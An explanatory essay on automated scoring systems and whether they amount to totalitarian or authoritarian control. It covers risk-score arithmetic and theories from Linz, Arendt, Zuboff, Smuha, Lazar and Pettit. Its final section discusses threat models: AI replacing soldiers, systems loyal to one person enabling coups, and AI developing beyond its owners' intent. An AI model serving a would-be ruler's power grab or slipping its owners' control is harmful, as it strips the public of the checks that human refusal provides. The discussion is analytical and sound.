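# Automated Decision Systems and the Difference Between Totalitarian and Authoritarian Control

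## What automated decision systems are, and how totalitarian rule differs from authoritarian rule

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or flag that an official or firm acts on. Banks use these systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applications, welfare agencies to pick claims for investigation, and some police forces to choose whom to visit. Critics often call the practice totalitarian. That word has a fairly precise history, as does "authoritarian", which describes a narrower kind of rule that shuts out political competition but leaves people a good deal of private and social life. Whether scoring could give a state or a group of firms totalitarian control depends partly on how the software works and partly on what the two words mean.

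### From data to consequence

A welfare agency might pay housing benefit to 10,000 households and hold a record on each one, with declared income, household size, past addresses and the wages that employers reported to the tax office. Software turns each record into a risk score from 0 to 100, which estimates how likely a person is to do something, in this case to claim money wrongly. The agency has set a threshold of 70, and the software flags every household above it. Payments to those households stop until they prove their claims. People decided each of these steps in advance, including what to predict and what happens to households above the threshold.

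Flags are often wrong, mostly because honest households far outnumber the others. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 households claim wrongly, and a good system flags 90% of those 200 and only 5% of everybody else. It flags 180 households correctly and 490 (5% of 9,800) incorrectly. The 490 are false positives, people flagged who do not have the trait the system looks for. Precision, the share of flagged people who do have the trait, is 180 out of 670, or about 27%. Nearly three in four of the households that lose their payments have done nothing wrong. If the agency raised the threshold to 85, precision would usually go up, but the system would miss more wrong claims, so somebody has to decide which mistake is worse.

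The score itself can come about in two ways. In a rule-based system an official or programmer writes the rules, for instance 30 points if declared income falls more than a tenth below the employer's figure, and 15 points for a second change of address within a year. Anyone who has the rules can work out the score by hand. In a learned system the programmers supply past cases together with their outcomes, and a fitting procedure finds the weights that best reproduce those outcomes. A common version, logistic regression, first adds up the facts about a person, each multiplied by its weight:

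z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It then turns the sum into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. Larger models combine hundreds of decision trees or use neural networks, so there is no short formula to inspect. A learned system also inherits any oddities in the past cases, because it predicts what investigators found. If investigators used to visit mostly one district, most of the claims proven wrong will come from that district, and its residents will get higher scores whether or not they cheat more.

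Some automated systems make the decision, while others advise an official. If the system decides, a payment stops overnight without any official looking at the case. If it advises, it sends a flag to a caseworker, who may overrule it. The difference is smaller in practice if the caseworker gets eighty flags a day, cannot see the reasons behind them, and has to justify her decision each time she disagrees with the computer but never when she agrees. A blacklist automates only enforcement, cutting off listed people's access to certain goods or services without estimating anything about them.

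### What the two political words mean

Automated decision systems are not totalitarian or authoritarian in themselves, since a housing office and a secret police could run much the same program. The word "totalitarian" is about a century old. According to Linz's *Further Reflections on Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes*, opponents of Italian Fascism invented it and the Fascists later adopted it. Mussolini's formula, which Brooker quotes in *Non Democratic Regimes*, was "everything in the State, nothing outside of the State, nothing against the State". From 1933, outside observers used the word for Fascist Italy, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union together. Older terms such as dictatorship and police state seemed to miss what was new about these regimes, which *Why Should We Care about Totalitarianism?* identifies as a combination of mass mobilisation, an expanding state, the monopoly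 of one party and "active population engineering".

That left many dictatorships without a name of their own. In 1964 the Spanish political scientist Juan Linz argued that Franco's Spain was neither a democracy nor a totalitarian state, and was not necessarily becoming either. His definition of an authoritarian regime has four parts, and Linz and Stepan contrast each with totalitarian rule in *Modern Nondemocratic Regimes*.

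The first part is limited pluralism. An authoritarian regime tolerates some organisations that it did not create, though they do not answer to voters. Brooker notes that Franco left the Catholic Church a measure of independence and influence. Totalitarian rulers eliminate nearly all such organisations. Second, authoritarian rulers have a mentality, whereas totalitarian rulers have an ideology. A mentality is a way of thinking that is more emotional than reasoned, is less concerned with the future, and does not describe a perfect society. Third, authoritarian rulers do little to mobilise people, except at certain moments, whereas a totalitarian regime enrols them in many compulsory organisations and disapproves of private life. Fourth, the limits on an authoritarian leader's power are ill-defined on paper but "actually quite predictable". Under totalitarian rule nobody can predict them, including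 the leader's own circle. Of the nine members of Stalin's Politburo in 1930, five had disappeared or died by shooting by 1937.

Linz and Stepan add a post-totalitarian type, which describes most of the Soviet bloc after Stalin's death and matters a good deal for automated scoring. The official ideology and compulsory organisations remained, but people had largely stopped believing in them, and bored members turned up because they had to. János Kádár, who ran Hungary, summed up the attitude: "Those who are not against us are for us." The worst repression ended, yet security services such as East Germany's Stasi sometimes became more pervasive than before. Wide surveillance can therefore go together with modest demands on what people think.

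The categories are also very unequal in size. Linz and Stepan looked at ratings of political rights and civil liberties for 1978 to 1987 and found 125 countries that were not stable democracies. Only nine of them received the worst possible ratings every year. If one calls those nine totalitarian, the label "authoritarian" has to cover the other 116, about 93%. Because "authoritarian" applies to most governments that are not democracies, calling a regime or its methods totalitarian is a much stronger claim and needs much more evidence.

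Eight years before Linz's article Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, both then at Harvard, had tried to pin down totalitarian dictatorship with a list. The second edition of their book, Friedrich and Brzezinski's *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1965), gives six traits:

1. an elaborate ideology that covers all of life and looks forward to a final, perfected age;
2. a single mass party, typically under one man;
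3. a system of terror, physical or psychic, in the hands of the party or the secret police;
4. nearly complete control of mass communication, which modern technology makes possible;
5. similar control of all weapons of combat;
6. central control and direction of the economy.

Friedrich and Brzezinski called these six traits a syndrome because they belong together and support one another. Brooker points out that four of the six have a technological side, so technology was part of the concept well before anyone scored citizens by computer. Friedrich and Brzezinski thought control was never complete, and wrote of "islands of separateness", such as churches and universities, where a person could keep some distance from the regime. They also expected police terror to fade in time, as a new generation made conformity a habit.

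Bäcker and Rak (2021) object that the list sets no threshold for having a trait, and that its creators never said whether the traits are essential or merely typical. This is a good objection, because democracies also keep most heavy weapons in the hands of the state, so simply counting traits proves little.

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who fled the Nazis in 1933, focused on what totalitarian regimes were trying to do to people. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she argued that totalitarian government differs in its essence from tyranny and dictatorship. She counted only two cases, Hitler's Germany from 1938 and the Soviet Union under Stalin from 1929, with its post-war satellites as extensions. The goal, in a phrase that Brooker quotes, was the "permanent domination of each single individual in each and every sphere of life". After the police had destroyed the real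 opposition, they turned on "objective enemies", people who had committed no crime but shared some characteristic that the rulers could declare criminal at any moment. In the last stage they chose victims at random. A risk score is uncomfortably similar in that it also singles people out for their characteristics before anyone has shown that they did something, but its purpose and consequences are different. The category of objective enemies supplied new victims for purges and exterminations once no opponents remained, while a benefit office is looking for a fact that it can check.

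Arendt (1961) stated the difference most clearly in "What Is Authority?", an essay in *Between Past and Future*. She wrote that authoritarian regimes restrict freedom, tyrannies and dictatorships abolish political freedom, and only totalitarian regimes aim at "the total elimination of spontaneity itself". By spontaneity she meant the most elementary form of freedom, the ability to start something that nobody had foreseen. For this reason, according to an earlier version of the essay, Church Life Journal's *Authority in the 20th Century*, terror and the camps served more to condition people than to frighten them, and independent initiative was an obstacle even when it came from supporters, because nobody could predict it.

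Arendt compares authoritarian government to a pyramid. The source of its authority lies outside and above it, in something like God's commandments or the law of nature, and power passes down from the top through layers that each hold a little less than the one above. Because the rulers did not write the highest law, others can hold them to it. She describes tyranny as the same pyramid without its middle layers, so that the ruler at the top governs by force over a mass of isolated and equally powerless people. She compares totalitarian rule to an onion. The leader sits in an empty space at the centre, surrounded by the elite formations, the party bureaucracy, the ordinary members and the front organisations of sympathisers. Each layer looks like the normal world to the more radical layer inside it and like the radical core to the milder layer outside. A party member surrounded by sympathisers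 can thus believe that his views differ only slightly from everyone's, and the whole structure becomes, in her words, "shock-proof" against facts.

Two details of Arendt's account bear on administration by computer. Hitler's orders often went unpublished, even though people's lives depended on obeying them, because a published rule might have become stable. She also attributed government by "anonymous decision", which she elsewhere called rule by nobody, to bureaucratic tyranny. On her account, a faceless administrative process is a bad sign, but not a sign of totalitarianism.

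Arendt used the word "authoritarian" differently from Linz. She regarded the one-party dictatorships of her century as new kinds of tyranny, and the Catholic Church as the only truly authoritarian institution to survive into modern times. She would presumably have classed Franco's Spain, the model for Linz's category, as a dictatorship. Linz's sense is now the usual one in political science.

### The dispute over the distinction

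Arendt argued that authoritarian government differs in kind from tyranny, because it remains tied to the freedom it limits and would become a tyranny if it abolished that freedom altogether. Many people instead see a single scale of lost freedom, with totalitarian rule at the far end. Arendt attributed this view to liberal writers who think of history as the progress of freedom and of every setback as a reversal of that progress. Her distinction separates the ideas well, but it does not show that actual regimes fit neatly on one side or the other.

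Historians of daily life have questioned whether totalitarian regimes controlled what people thought. Brooker reports from one study that local party leaders in Nazi Germany could make townspeople attend meetings and act enthusiastic, but that this was largely a "mutually agreed charade". If even the Nazis did not control people's thoughts, perhaps totalitarian rule was just harsher authoritarian rule. Linz answers that such findings refute only a crude picture of a society completely controlled by its rulers. Totalitarian rule is an ideal type that real governments approach but do not match, and the attempt to shape a whole society's values and behaviour is distinctive even when it falls short. He cites the historian Emilio Gentile, who wrote of Fascist Italy that the failure of the totalitarian project does not prove that no such project existed.

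But Linz also concedes much to the other side. He had called Italy a case of "arrested totalitarianism", and he quotes with approval François Furet's remark that Germany was less totalitarian in 1937 than in 1942. He also discusses Alexandra Barahona de Brito's work on the South American juntas, which found "pockets" of totalitarian logic in otherwise authoritarian regimes, close to the agencies that carried out repression. In Chile, for example, kidnappers from a unit that officially did not exist filled out forms about their victims. It seems that the aims of the two kinds of rule differ in kind while their results differ by degree, and that one state may contain both. This is a reason to examine each scoring system individually rather than infer its character from the type of government that runs it.

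The other common criticism is that "totalitarian" was a Cold War label, useful mainly for associating the Soviet Union with Hitler's crimes. This is partly right, since politicians did use the word in anti-communist polemics, nearly a dozen theorists coined their own definitions, and by around 1970 some scholars wanted to drop it. Linz replies that the concept is older than the Cold War, and that dissidents in Eastern Europe, who had no reason to please Washington, found it useful when they discovered the Western literature. He also reports that many of Franco's opponents in Spain disliked the milder word "authoritarian" because they felt it would make the regime look legitimate. Both words therefore carry moral judgments, and people choose the one that suits their argument. Linz did accept the narrower criticism that by the 1970s "totalitarian" no longer described the Soviet bloc, and he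 introduced the post-totalitarian type in response. Research has since moved towards hybrid regimes, which mix democratic and authoritarian features, but Ptáčník argues in *Perspectives of Using J.J. Linz's Methodology in Research on Non-Democracies* that Linz's method is not outdated and can include them.

Linz and Arendt disagreed about terror, and this matters more for automated systems than either objection. Arendt saw terror as the core of totalitarian rule. Linz left it out of his definition, partly because Cuba seemed to him to have had the other elements with less terror. He defined totalitarian rule by its attempt to organise political life and society completely. If Arendt is right, no amount of scoring is totalitarian without camps and secret police behind it. On Linz's definition, a state could in principle become totalitarian with much less violence, so software that sorts people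 in every part of their lives is more plausibly totalitarian.

### Five questions for any system

The five questions below are a working test devised for this reference. They draw on these authors, none of whom proposed the test or had software in mind.

*Reach* is the number of areas of a person's life that a system affects. The idea comes from Arendt's "every sphere of life" and, conversely, from Friedrich and Brzezinski's islands of separateness. *Linkage* is whether data or penalties from one area carry over into another. Linz suggested comparing regimes by their everyday mechanisms of control as well as their death tolls. One mechanism he named was "political tests" for jobs, travel and education. Such a test is linkage done on paper, because a person's politics decide whether he may study.

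*Exit* is whether a person can get the same good from someone who does not use the score. Limited pluralism implies some exit, because a private employer or a church can still help a person whom the state has turned away. Central direction of the economy removes it. *Appeal* is whether an independent body can overturn a decision and stop the system. It draws on Arendt's contrast between rulers under a law and rulers who keep their orders secret, and on Linz's point about predictability. *Aim* is whether a system is meant to secure compliance on particular matters or to reshape conduct and belief as a whole. It draws on Arendt's discussion of spontaneity and Linz's of mobilisation.

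| Question | Points to totalitarian control | Points to authoritarian control |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Work, housing, travel, schooling, friendships and opinions all count | A few areas count, mainly those that touch the rulers' hold on power |
| Linkage | A bad mark in one area brings penalties in the rest | Penalties stay in their own area, except for known opponents |
| Exit | Nobody supplies the good without the score | Some firms, churches or informal markets still do |
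| Appeal | No outside body can intervene, and the criteria are secret or shift without notice | Courts fix ordinary errors fairly predictably but keep out of political cases |
| Aim | People must change as a whole and show enthusiasm | People must comply on certain points, and silence is enough |

The imaginary housing agency affects one area of life and does not share its flags with other bodies. Claimants have no exit, because no other body pays the benefit. If a tribunal can overturn the agency's decisions, and its only aim is to get claims right, the lack of exit does not make it authoritarian. Plenty of public offices in democracies offer no exit either. But suppose the flag also barred a household from trains and the better schools, the sort of arrangement many people associate with China's social credit system, and attendance at party meetings lowered the score. The answers on reach,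 linkage and aim would then be different, even though the software had barely changed.

Some systems will fall between the two columns, much as East Germany did in its last decades, when the state had wide reach and allowed hardly any exit but its rulers mostly settled for outward conformity. Some questions are also harder to answer than others. Anyone who obtains the rules and the data-sharing agreements can check reach and linkage, but aim has to be inferred from what the score rewards, and officials will describe almost any score as a way to build trust. The test leaves out terror because a scoring system does not itself carry out arrests. Even five totalitarian answers would therefore show only that the system suits a totalitarian state. On Arendt's view, one would still need evidence of police terror to call the state itself totalitarian.

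Firms fit the scheme less well because all the definitions above concern governments, and a group of lenders has no single party and no ideology to enforce. But if every lender, landlord and employer in a country bought the same score, the resulting private system could resemble a totalitarian one in reach, linkage and exit, even if no ruler had planned it. It would be most likely to differ in aim, since a lender wants its money back and has little reason to care what the borrower believes.

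## Conceptual arguments: is automated scoring totalitarian, authoritarian or something else?

The older political vocabulary has no good word for a lender who scores every part of a borrower's life but doesn't care what the borrower believes. Some theorists stretch "totalitarian" to cover such cases, and others coin a new term. Several of the better arguments are about when power over other people is wrong, not about types of regime.

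### Diamond's "postmodern totalitarianism"

The American political scientist Larry Diamond (2019) warned in *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* that advances in digital technology, including AI, could fuel a "postmodern totalitarianism", and gave China's projects of digital surveillance and social control as his example.

Diamond's argument starts with social media companies, which make money by collecting personal data to target advertisements, so detailed records of what people do already exist. Governments want those records, and AI makes it practical to search them. A state with both the records and AI can follow its citizens' daily lives and treat them accordingly, which Diamond concludes would be a new form of totalitarian control. According to *To free or not to free?* (Figueredo Rodríquez, 2022), a review in a student magazine, his example is the social credit system, which he says the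 Chinese state uses to search people's digital footprints for signs of political and social reliability.

The last step is weak because wide surveillance can go with modest demands on people, as it did in late East Germany. The word "postmodern" implies that something is missing from the older pattern without specifying what. Figueredo Rodríquez switches to "postmodern authoritarianism" partway through explaining the idea and doesn't comment on the change, which suggests that the choice of noun matters little to the argument. Figueredo Rodríquez also objects that Diamond ties the danger too closely to authoritarian states, when politicians in democracies use these tools for undemocratic ends too. Cambridge Analytica's psychological profiling of American voters in 2016 is the obvious example.

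China might still be totalitarian on other grounds. *Life in China's Surveillance State* (2019), a book review in RealClearBooks, takes its definition from the historian Robert Conquest, for whom a totalitarian state recognises no limits to its authority in any sphere of life and extends that authority as far as it can. The reviewer thinks that China under Xi Jinping fits pretty well. But Conquest's test concerns what a state claims the right to do, and a state could claim unlimited authority without using computers. On the scoring itself, *The Global Age of Algorithm*, an article in the Made in China Journal, takes the opposite view and treats headlines such as The Economist's "China Invents the Digital Totalitarian State" as hyperbole. Settling that disagreement requires evidence of how Chinese offices use the scores, which a definition cannot provide.

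In an earlier commentary, *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone*, Diamond and Mitchell also warned that repressive technology developed in China tends to spread to other authoritarian regimes. That is plausible, but it counts against the totalitarian label. If a military dictatorship with little or no ideology can buy the same cameras and software, then the equipment is not what makes a regime totalitarian.

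### Zuboff's instrumentarian power

Shoshana Zuboff, an emeritus professor at Harvard Business School, thinks the word "totalitarian" misleads people. In *The Surveillance Threat Is Not What Orwell Imagined* (2019), an essay for the seventieth anniversary of Orwell's *1984*, she argued that readers had learned to fear mass surveillance by the state and so missed a different threat from private companies.

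Shoshana Zuboff uses the term surveillance capitalism for a business in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what they will do next, and sell the predictions to other businesses. Competition then pushes the companies to steer behaviour, because that is the surest way to predict it. Her clearest example is Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around real streets looking for imaginary creatures. Businesses such as McDonald's and Starbucks paid for each visit, and the game's engineers led players to their doors without the players' knowledge. USQ Pressbooks' *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, a glossary of her terms, lists this kind of steering as "herding", which means controlling key parts of people's immediate surroundings to remove the alternatives.

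Zuboff calls the resulting power instrumentarian because it works through digital instruments. She replaces Orwell's Big Brother with "Big Other", the impersonal network of devices that monitors people and shapes what they do. Most of the contrast with totalitarian power in the table below comes from her essay. The rows on goals and monopoly also draw on a summary of her book on the website Bye Bye Facebook.

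| Point of comparison | Totalitarian power | Instrumentarian power |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | A state | Private companies that own the digital infrastructure |
| How it works | Murder and terror | Remote monitoring and cues that people seldom notice |
| What the holders monopolise | The means of violence | Knowledge, since they know a lot about users and users know little about them |
| What they want | To possess each person from the inside | To be certain what people will do |
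| Attitude to belief | People must hold the right beliefs | Any belief will do if the network can record it |
| Why it meets little resistance | People are afraid | People underrate it, because it does not hurt them |

This is a real difference when it comes to belief, where an advertiser is more relaxed than most dictators. Franco wanted silence on certain subjects, but an advertiser is happy for people to talk as much as they like.

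The contrast is less secure if the comparison is with Arendt's totalitarian rulers, who wanted to eliminate spontaneity, rather than Orwell's. Bryan Alexander's *Reading the Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, a set of book-club notes, quotes Zuboff on the technology companies' "all-out war on accidents, mistakes, and randomness". The two ambitions look rather alike, but they differ in how far the powerful will go, since an advertiser who wrongly predicts someone's behaviour loses a sale and does not have the person arrested.

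Zuboff's account also fits advertising better than it fits decisions about people. A lender who refuses a loan because of a risk score has predicted the borrower's behavior without steering it. Steering happens only if borrowers learn what raises the score and change how they live, or if the lender uses the score to push them. Some of what Zuboff describes is also older than computers. Alexander reasonably asks whether human resources departments don't already watch people and apply policies to them. Zuboff's best answer would probably be about scale and secrecy, not a new kind of power.

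Zuboff's later work makes the separation harder to maintain. According to Blue Labyrinths' *Zuboff's Dystopia* (2026), she came to regard surveillance capitalism as the fundamental source of the decline of democracy. On this view, algorithms spread extremist misinformation because it holds people's attention, which earns money, and no one needs to favour its politics. If that is right, a system that is indifferent to what people believe can help movements with strong political beliefs. But this is a causal claim about elections and parties, and the definition of instrumentarian power doesn't establish it.

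### Rule by nobody

Zuboff's Big Other is faceless, like the bureaucracy that Arendt described as rule by nobody. Arendt defines tyranny as government that does not have to account for itself. In a developed bureaucracy, every official applies rules that somebody else wrote, so a citizen with a grievance finds no one who can answer for the decision. She therefore considers rule by nobody a kind of tyranny, even though no single person rules.

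A household that loses its housing benefit because of a risk score may find it especially hard to reach anyone responsible. The caseworker points to the score, the programmers point to the agency's specification, and the agency points to the law and perhaps to a contract that keeps the software secret. Yet people made the choices at every step, including where to set the threshold and whether to stop payments before the household could reply. The problem is serious, but a legislature can fix it by naming an official who must explain the decision and can reverse it.

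*Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021), an article on Arendt and algorithms, goes beyond responsibility and uses three of Arendt's ideas. Plurality means that people meet as distinct individuals and as equals. Natality is the capacity to begin something new. Judgment is the ability to assess a particular case by imagining how it looks to others, rather than simply applying a rule. Democracies need places where people practise all three together, and the article finds them in workplaces and parents' groups as well as in politics. An algorithm treats a person as a bundle of data points, a "what" rather than a "who", and relies on past correlations continuing to hold. People cannot change its decisions by argument, so they can only game it. As algorithms take over more decisions, the places where people practise plurality, natality and judgment shrink.

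The article considers the objection that more data would let the software treat each person more individually. It replies that the software would still be sorting people into categories, though finer ones, and only into the categories it records. This seems right for a scoring system. A housing agency that records 400 facts about a tenant instead of 40 still has no entry for the reason she gives when a caseworker asks her.

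Another objection is that algorithms can produce new things, and the reply to it is weaker now than it was in 2021. It was reasonable then to say that software recombines old patterns within a single domain. In the article's example, a recipe program could not realise that friends who have come to dinner would rather order pizza and talk about their relationship. General-purpose language models now move easily between subjects and would very likely suggest the pizza. People can also argue with them, sometimes successfully. The reply still holds for the fitted formulas that most benefit offices and lenders use, and even when a program can be persuaded, it remains an open question who is responsible for its decisions.

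*Old Facts, New Beginnings* accepts algorithms for tasks with settled goals and clear criteria of success, but not for social work, where the client and the social worker have to find out together what the goal is. The concern is that these systems accumulate, because each new one looks harmless by itself and returning to human decisions may be much harder. This argument does not make algorithmic decisions totalitarian. The closest the article comes to that claim is its remark that undemocratic rulers often suppress shared decision-making, probably because they fear that people will enjoy it and want more.

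### Smuha's algorithmic rule by law

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha has worked out in more detail how automation might damage a democracy from inside. Smuha (2026), in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law*, a summary of her book, contrasts two conditions. Under the rule of law, legal rules restrain the people in power, apply to everyone equally and let citizens know where they stand. Under rule by law there are still laws, but they have lost their protective purpose and can become instruments of oppression. Her argument can be put in five steps:

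1. Law protects people partly because its wording is open, so that an official or judge can fit a general rule to an unusual case.
2. To automate a law, programmers have to turn the text into code, and in doing so they choose one interpretation in advance for everyone.
3. The code is often opaque, which makes it difficult for parliaments and courts to check what the executive is doing.
4. Whoever runs the system can change it for the whole population in a few clicks, without anyone noticing.
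5. Careless or hostile automation can therefore leave the law in force and remove the protection it gave.

Suppose a statute penalises households that "knowingly" misstate their income, and programmers turn this into 30 points for any declared figure more than a tenth below the employer's. The score doesn't depend on whether the household knew the figure was wrong. A caseworker would ask a seasonal waiter about the gap and learn that his hours changed in June. The software flags him along with people who lied, and does so in every town at once. Smuha speaks of a "rule of coders", since a few people now exercise in advance the discretion that thousands of officials used to exercise case by case.

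She thinks a government can reach this point through negligence or on purpose. Her example of negligence is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which algorithms scaled up a policy that was already much too rigid. Her examples of deliberate use are the US Department of Government Efficiency using algorithmic systems to end research grants connected with equity and diversity, and Hungary's plan to use facial recognition against Pride gatherings. She calls this a worst case, and not every automated system leads to it.

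The Dutch example shows both the force and the limits of the argument, because the policy itself was harsh and the software multiplied its effects. Officials can also use their discretion against people they dislike, and Smuha accepts that governments often introduce algorithms to prevent this. Her first step is strong where a fair result depends on a person's circumstances, but weak for something like a flat-rate pension that everyone receives at 67.

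The outcome she describes is closer to authoritarian rule than to totalitarian rule. Authoritarian rulers like to have laws, provided the laws do not bind them. Rigid code is nearly the opposite of Hitler's unpublished orders, except for the fourth step, because a rule that the executive can rewrite overnight and outsiders cannot read has much in common with a secret decree.

Smuha's claim that this can happen in a democracy has some comparative support. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) mapped AI systems from different kinds of regime across ten stages of design and use, and found that the features that help authoritarian control do not correspond neatly to regime type. Those features include mass data integration, overreliance on automation, gaps in oversight and the merging of civil and military systems. They do not depend on accurate or advanced software, so even a crude system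 can help authoritarian control if people cannot appeal its decisions.

### When power over people is legitimate

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, analyses automated power without needing the labels "totalitarian" or "authoritarian". In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems through which some people exercise power over others by substantially determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options are. On his account, one agent has power over another if it can significantly affect the other's interests, options, beliefs or desires and the other cannot do the same in return.

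Lazar measures such power in three ways. Degree is how much it can do to a person, and automation raises it by making penalties certain. A lender who can disable a car remotely after one missed payment has more power over the driver than one who must send debt collectors. Scope is how much of a person's life the power covers. Concentration is how many people are under it. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a score sold by Northpointe that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. A single person could once influence bail decisions in many American jurisdictions only through legislation or the courts, but Northpointe's chief executive could do so by choosing one definition of fairness over another.

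Lazar argues that any such power needs justifying, even if its holders use it well. It threatens individual freedom, puts people in unequal relations, and takes decisions about shared life away from the people who share it. Good results may outweigh these objections but do not remove them. To remove them, the holders of power must pursue justified ends, follow proper procedures and be the right people to decide.

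The system Apple and Google designed for contact-tracing apps during the COVID-19 pandemic shows why the last condition matters. The apps needed this system to work properly on phones, and the companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not feed into the work of human contact tracers. Lazar sets aside whether they struck the right balance. He objects that two companies made the choice for everybody when the public health authorities of democracies should have made it.

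The same test works fairly well for the housing agency. Recovering money that people claimed wrongly is a justified end. The procedure is proper if the agency treats like cases alike, gives reasons, lets claimants contest the flag and can dismiss staff who persistently abuse the system. If a software supplier set the threshold, the wrong people decided, even if the threshold is sensible. An authoritarian state might have justified ends and even tolerable procedures in ordinary cases, but it fails on authority because its citizens never had a say. Scope, degree and concentration then indicate how far it has moved towards total control. This is a more useful way to compare systems than choosing between two labels, though it doesn't specify where "authoritarian" should become "totalitarian".

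A simpler view is that AI just amplifies whatever its holder wants. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes AI as a power-enhancing technology that will help both people who want more democracy and people who want to centralise power. Lazar also calls these systems force multipliers, but he would add that they concentrate power by allowing fewer people to do more to others, which is a problem even when those few mean well.

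### Freedom as the absence of a master

The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have defended a republican view of freedom (unrelated to the American party). It holds that a person at the mercy of somebody else's unaccountable power is unfree, even if the holder means well and never uses that power. On the more familiar view, people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates the republican view with a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave still has a master, and he will probably take care to stay on the master's good side.

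Hamilton quotes Pettit's three-part definition of domination. Someone dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is possible without domination. A man who asks a friend to lock up the drinks cupboard has accepted the interference, and Pettit does not count it against his freedom.

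Hamilton applies this to advertising and social media. A man shopping for an engagement ring opens a private browser window because advertisements for rings might otherwise appear on his partner's screen. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour to suit a system he does not control. His adjustment takes only a few clicks, but a claimant who does not move house because a second change of address might raise her score is adapting in the same way.

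Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue nearly the opposite, as Hamilton reports. They hold that an algorithm cannot be a master because it has no will. It also removes the need for an official's discretion and is never hungry or in a bad mood, so automating a decision may reduce domination. But if a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, they add, citizens must have equal influence over the officials behind it, so that customers can challenge the decisions and the software does not just pass on its makers' will. Hamilton concludes, mostly rightly, that the two positions are compatible. Both make freedom depend on appeal, meaning whether the person who receives a score can hold its owners to account, though Sparks and Jayaram are more hopeful that this is possible.

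A harder objection comes from defenders of the familiar view. They can agree that the slave is unfree, but explain it by the high risk that the master will interfere. If interference were very unlikely, they would see little loss of freedom. Pettit would still consider the slave unfree, because the master could interfere. If a well-behaved government runs a benefits database that links tax, health and travel records, defenders of the familiar view can accept it until abuse becomes likely, whereas republicans already object if the government could abuse it with impunity. Smuha's point about negligence favours the republicans here, because the next government inherits the infrastructure and nobody can say how well that government will behave.

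However, domination does not distinguish totalitarian from authoritarian rule. Republican political theorists have found it in slavery, marriage and the workplace. It is a wrong that totalitarian states, authoritarian states and some credit bureaus all commit, to very different degrees.

### The argument from durability

Another argument about automated power concerns how long rulers can stay in control. It starts from economist Bryan Caplan's "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. In the highlights he posted on Econlib (2005), the best thing he could say about totalitarian regimes was that the main ones did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese go back to relatively normal lives.

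Caplan then asked whether a future regime might do better. In a passage he reproduced on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork, and warned that people who turn to world government as protection against other catastrophes might help bring about this one.

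More recent writers have described how AI could help totalitarian regimes last. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, lists three things that cut past regimes short: competition from other states, resistance at home and trouble over succession. AI might weaken all three. It might ease succession by storing the regime's ideology and goals in a system that does not die. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that AI could in effect store and copy an entire regime.

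The most concrete version of the argument concerns the soldiers, police officers, clerks and informers who do a ruler's work and can refuse to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) distinguishes two ways in which this restrains a government. If the government does too much harm to the part of the population from which its security forces come, they may overthrow it or let others do so. The forces can also refuse particular orders, either as whole organisations or individually. Automation weakens both restraints. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that AI systems could be loyal to a single person, which no army has ever been, and that the greatest concern is machines that replace soldiers altogether.

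That argument is persuasive about robot soldiers, but it applies only in part to automated scoring, which watches and sorts people. That work was certainly a bottleneck. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of Chinese policing, raises the question of who could monitor the footage from 20 million cameras, and the answer is AI. Dobson, in *The Mandarin in the Machine*, describes how data harvesting has replaced workplace informants and spying neighbours. But when a system flags someone, officers still have to make the arrest, and they can refuse.

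Automation may also shift a ruler's dependence from one group of people to another. A July 2026 article in the Journal of Democracy's *Subject: Digital technology* listing reports that the Chinese Communist Party has hired corporations to monitor public opinion online because the task is technologically demanding. Contractors are unarmed and probably easier to replace than an army, so the ruler is better off, but he still depends on other people.

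*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, also in the *Journal of Democracy*, gives the most direct reply to the durability argument by describing an "autocrat's calibration dilemma" in predicting who is a threat. A regime that sets a low threshold for labelling people "risky" sweeps up harmless people and provokes a backlash, but if it raises the threshold, it misses real opponents. More data will not remove the problem, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures.

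A hypothetical example shows how severe this can be. In a city of 10 million people with 1,000 serious organisers, a system that flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else would produce 900 correct flags and 99,990 false positives, a precision of under 1%. With a stricter threshold, it might flag half the organisers and 0.1% of everyone else. Precision would rise to about 5%, but the system would still produce 9,999 false positives and miss 500 organisers.

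This reply is strong against authoritarian rule, because an authoritarian ruler wants most people to feel safe as long as they keep quiet, and 100,000 wrongful police visits would undermine that. It is weaker against a totalitarian ruler of Arendt's kind, who in the last stage chose victims at random, because false positives help that ruler keep everybody frightened. A patient regime can also respond to a flag with something cheaper than a visit, such as closer monitoring, and then mistakes matter less.

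*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. Police can threaten a dissident into confessing or complying, but not a program. AI systems cross borders easily and may develop in ways their owners did not intend, and the workers they displace may become disaffected. This contradicts Forethought's picture of perfectly loyal machines. Which view is right depends on whether rulers can make AI systems reliably do what they want. If they can, losing people who can refuse orders is as dangerous as Forethought supposes. If not, a ruler who replaces his soldiers with AI still has an unreliable force. This dispute has little bearing on the simple scoring formulas in use today, which have no aims of their own.

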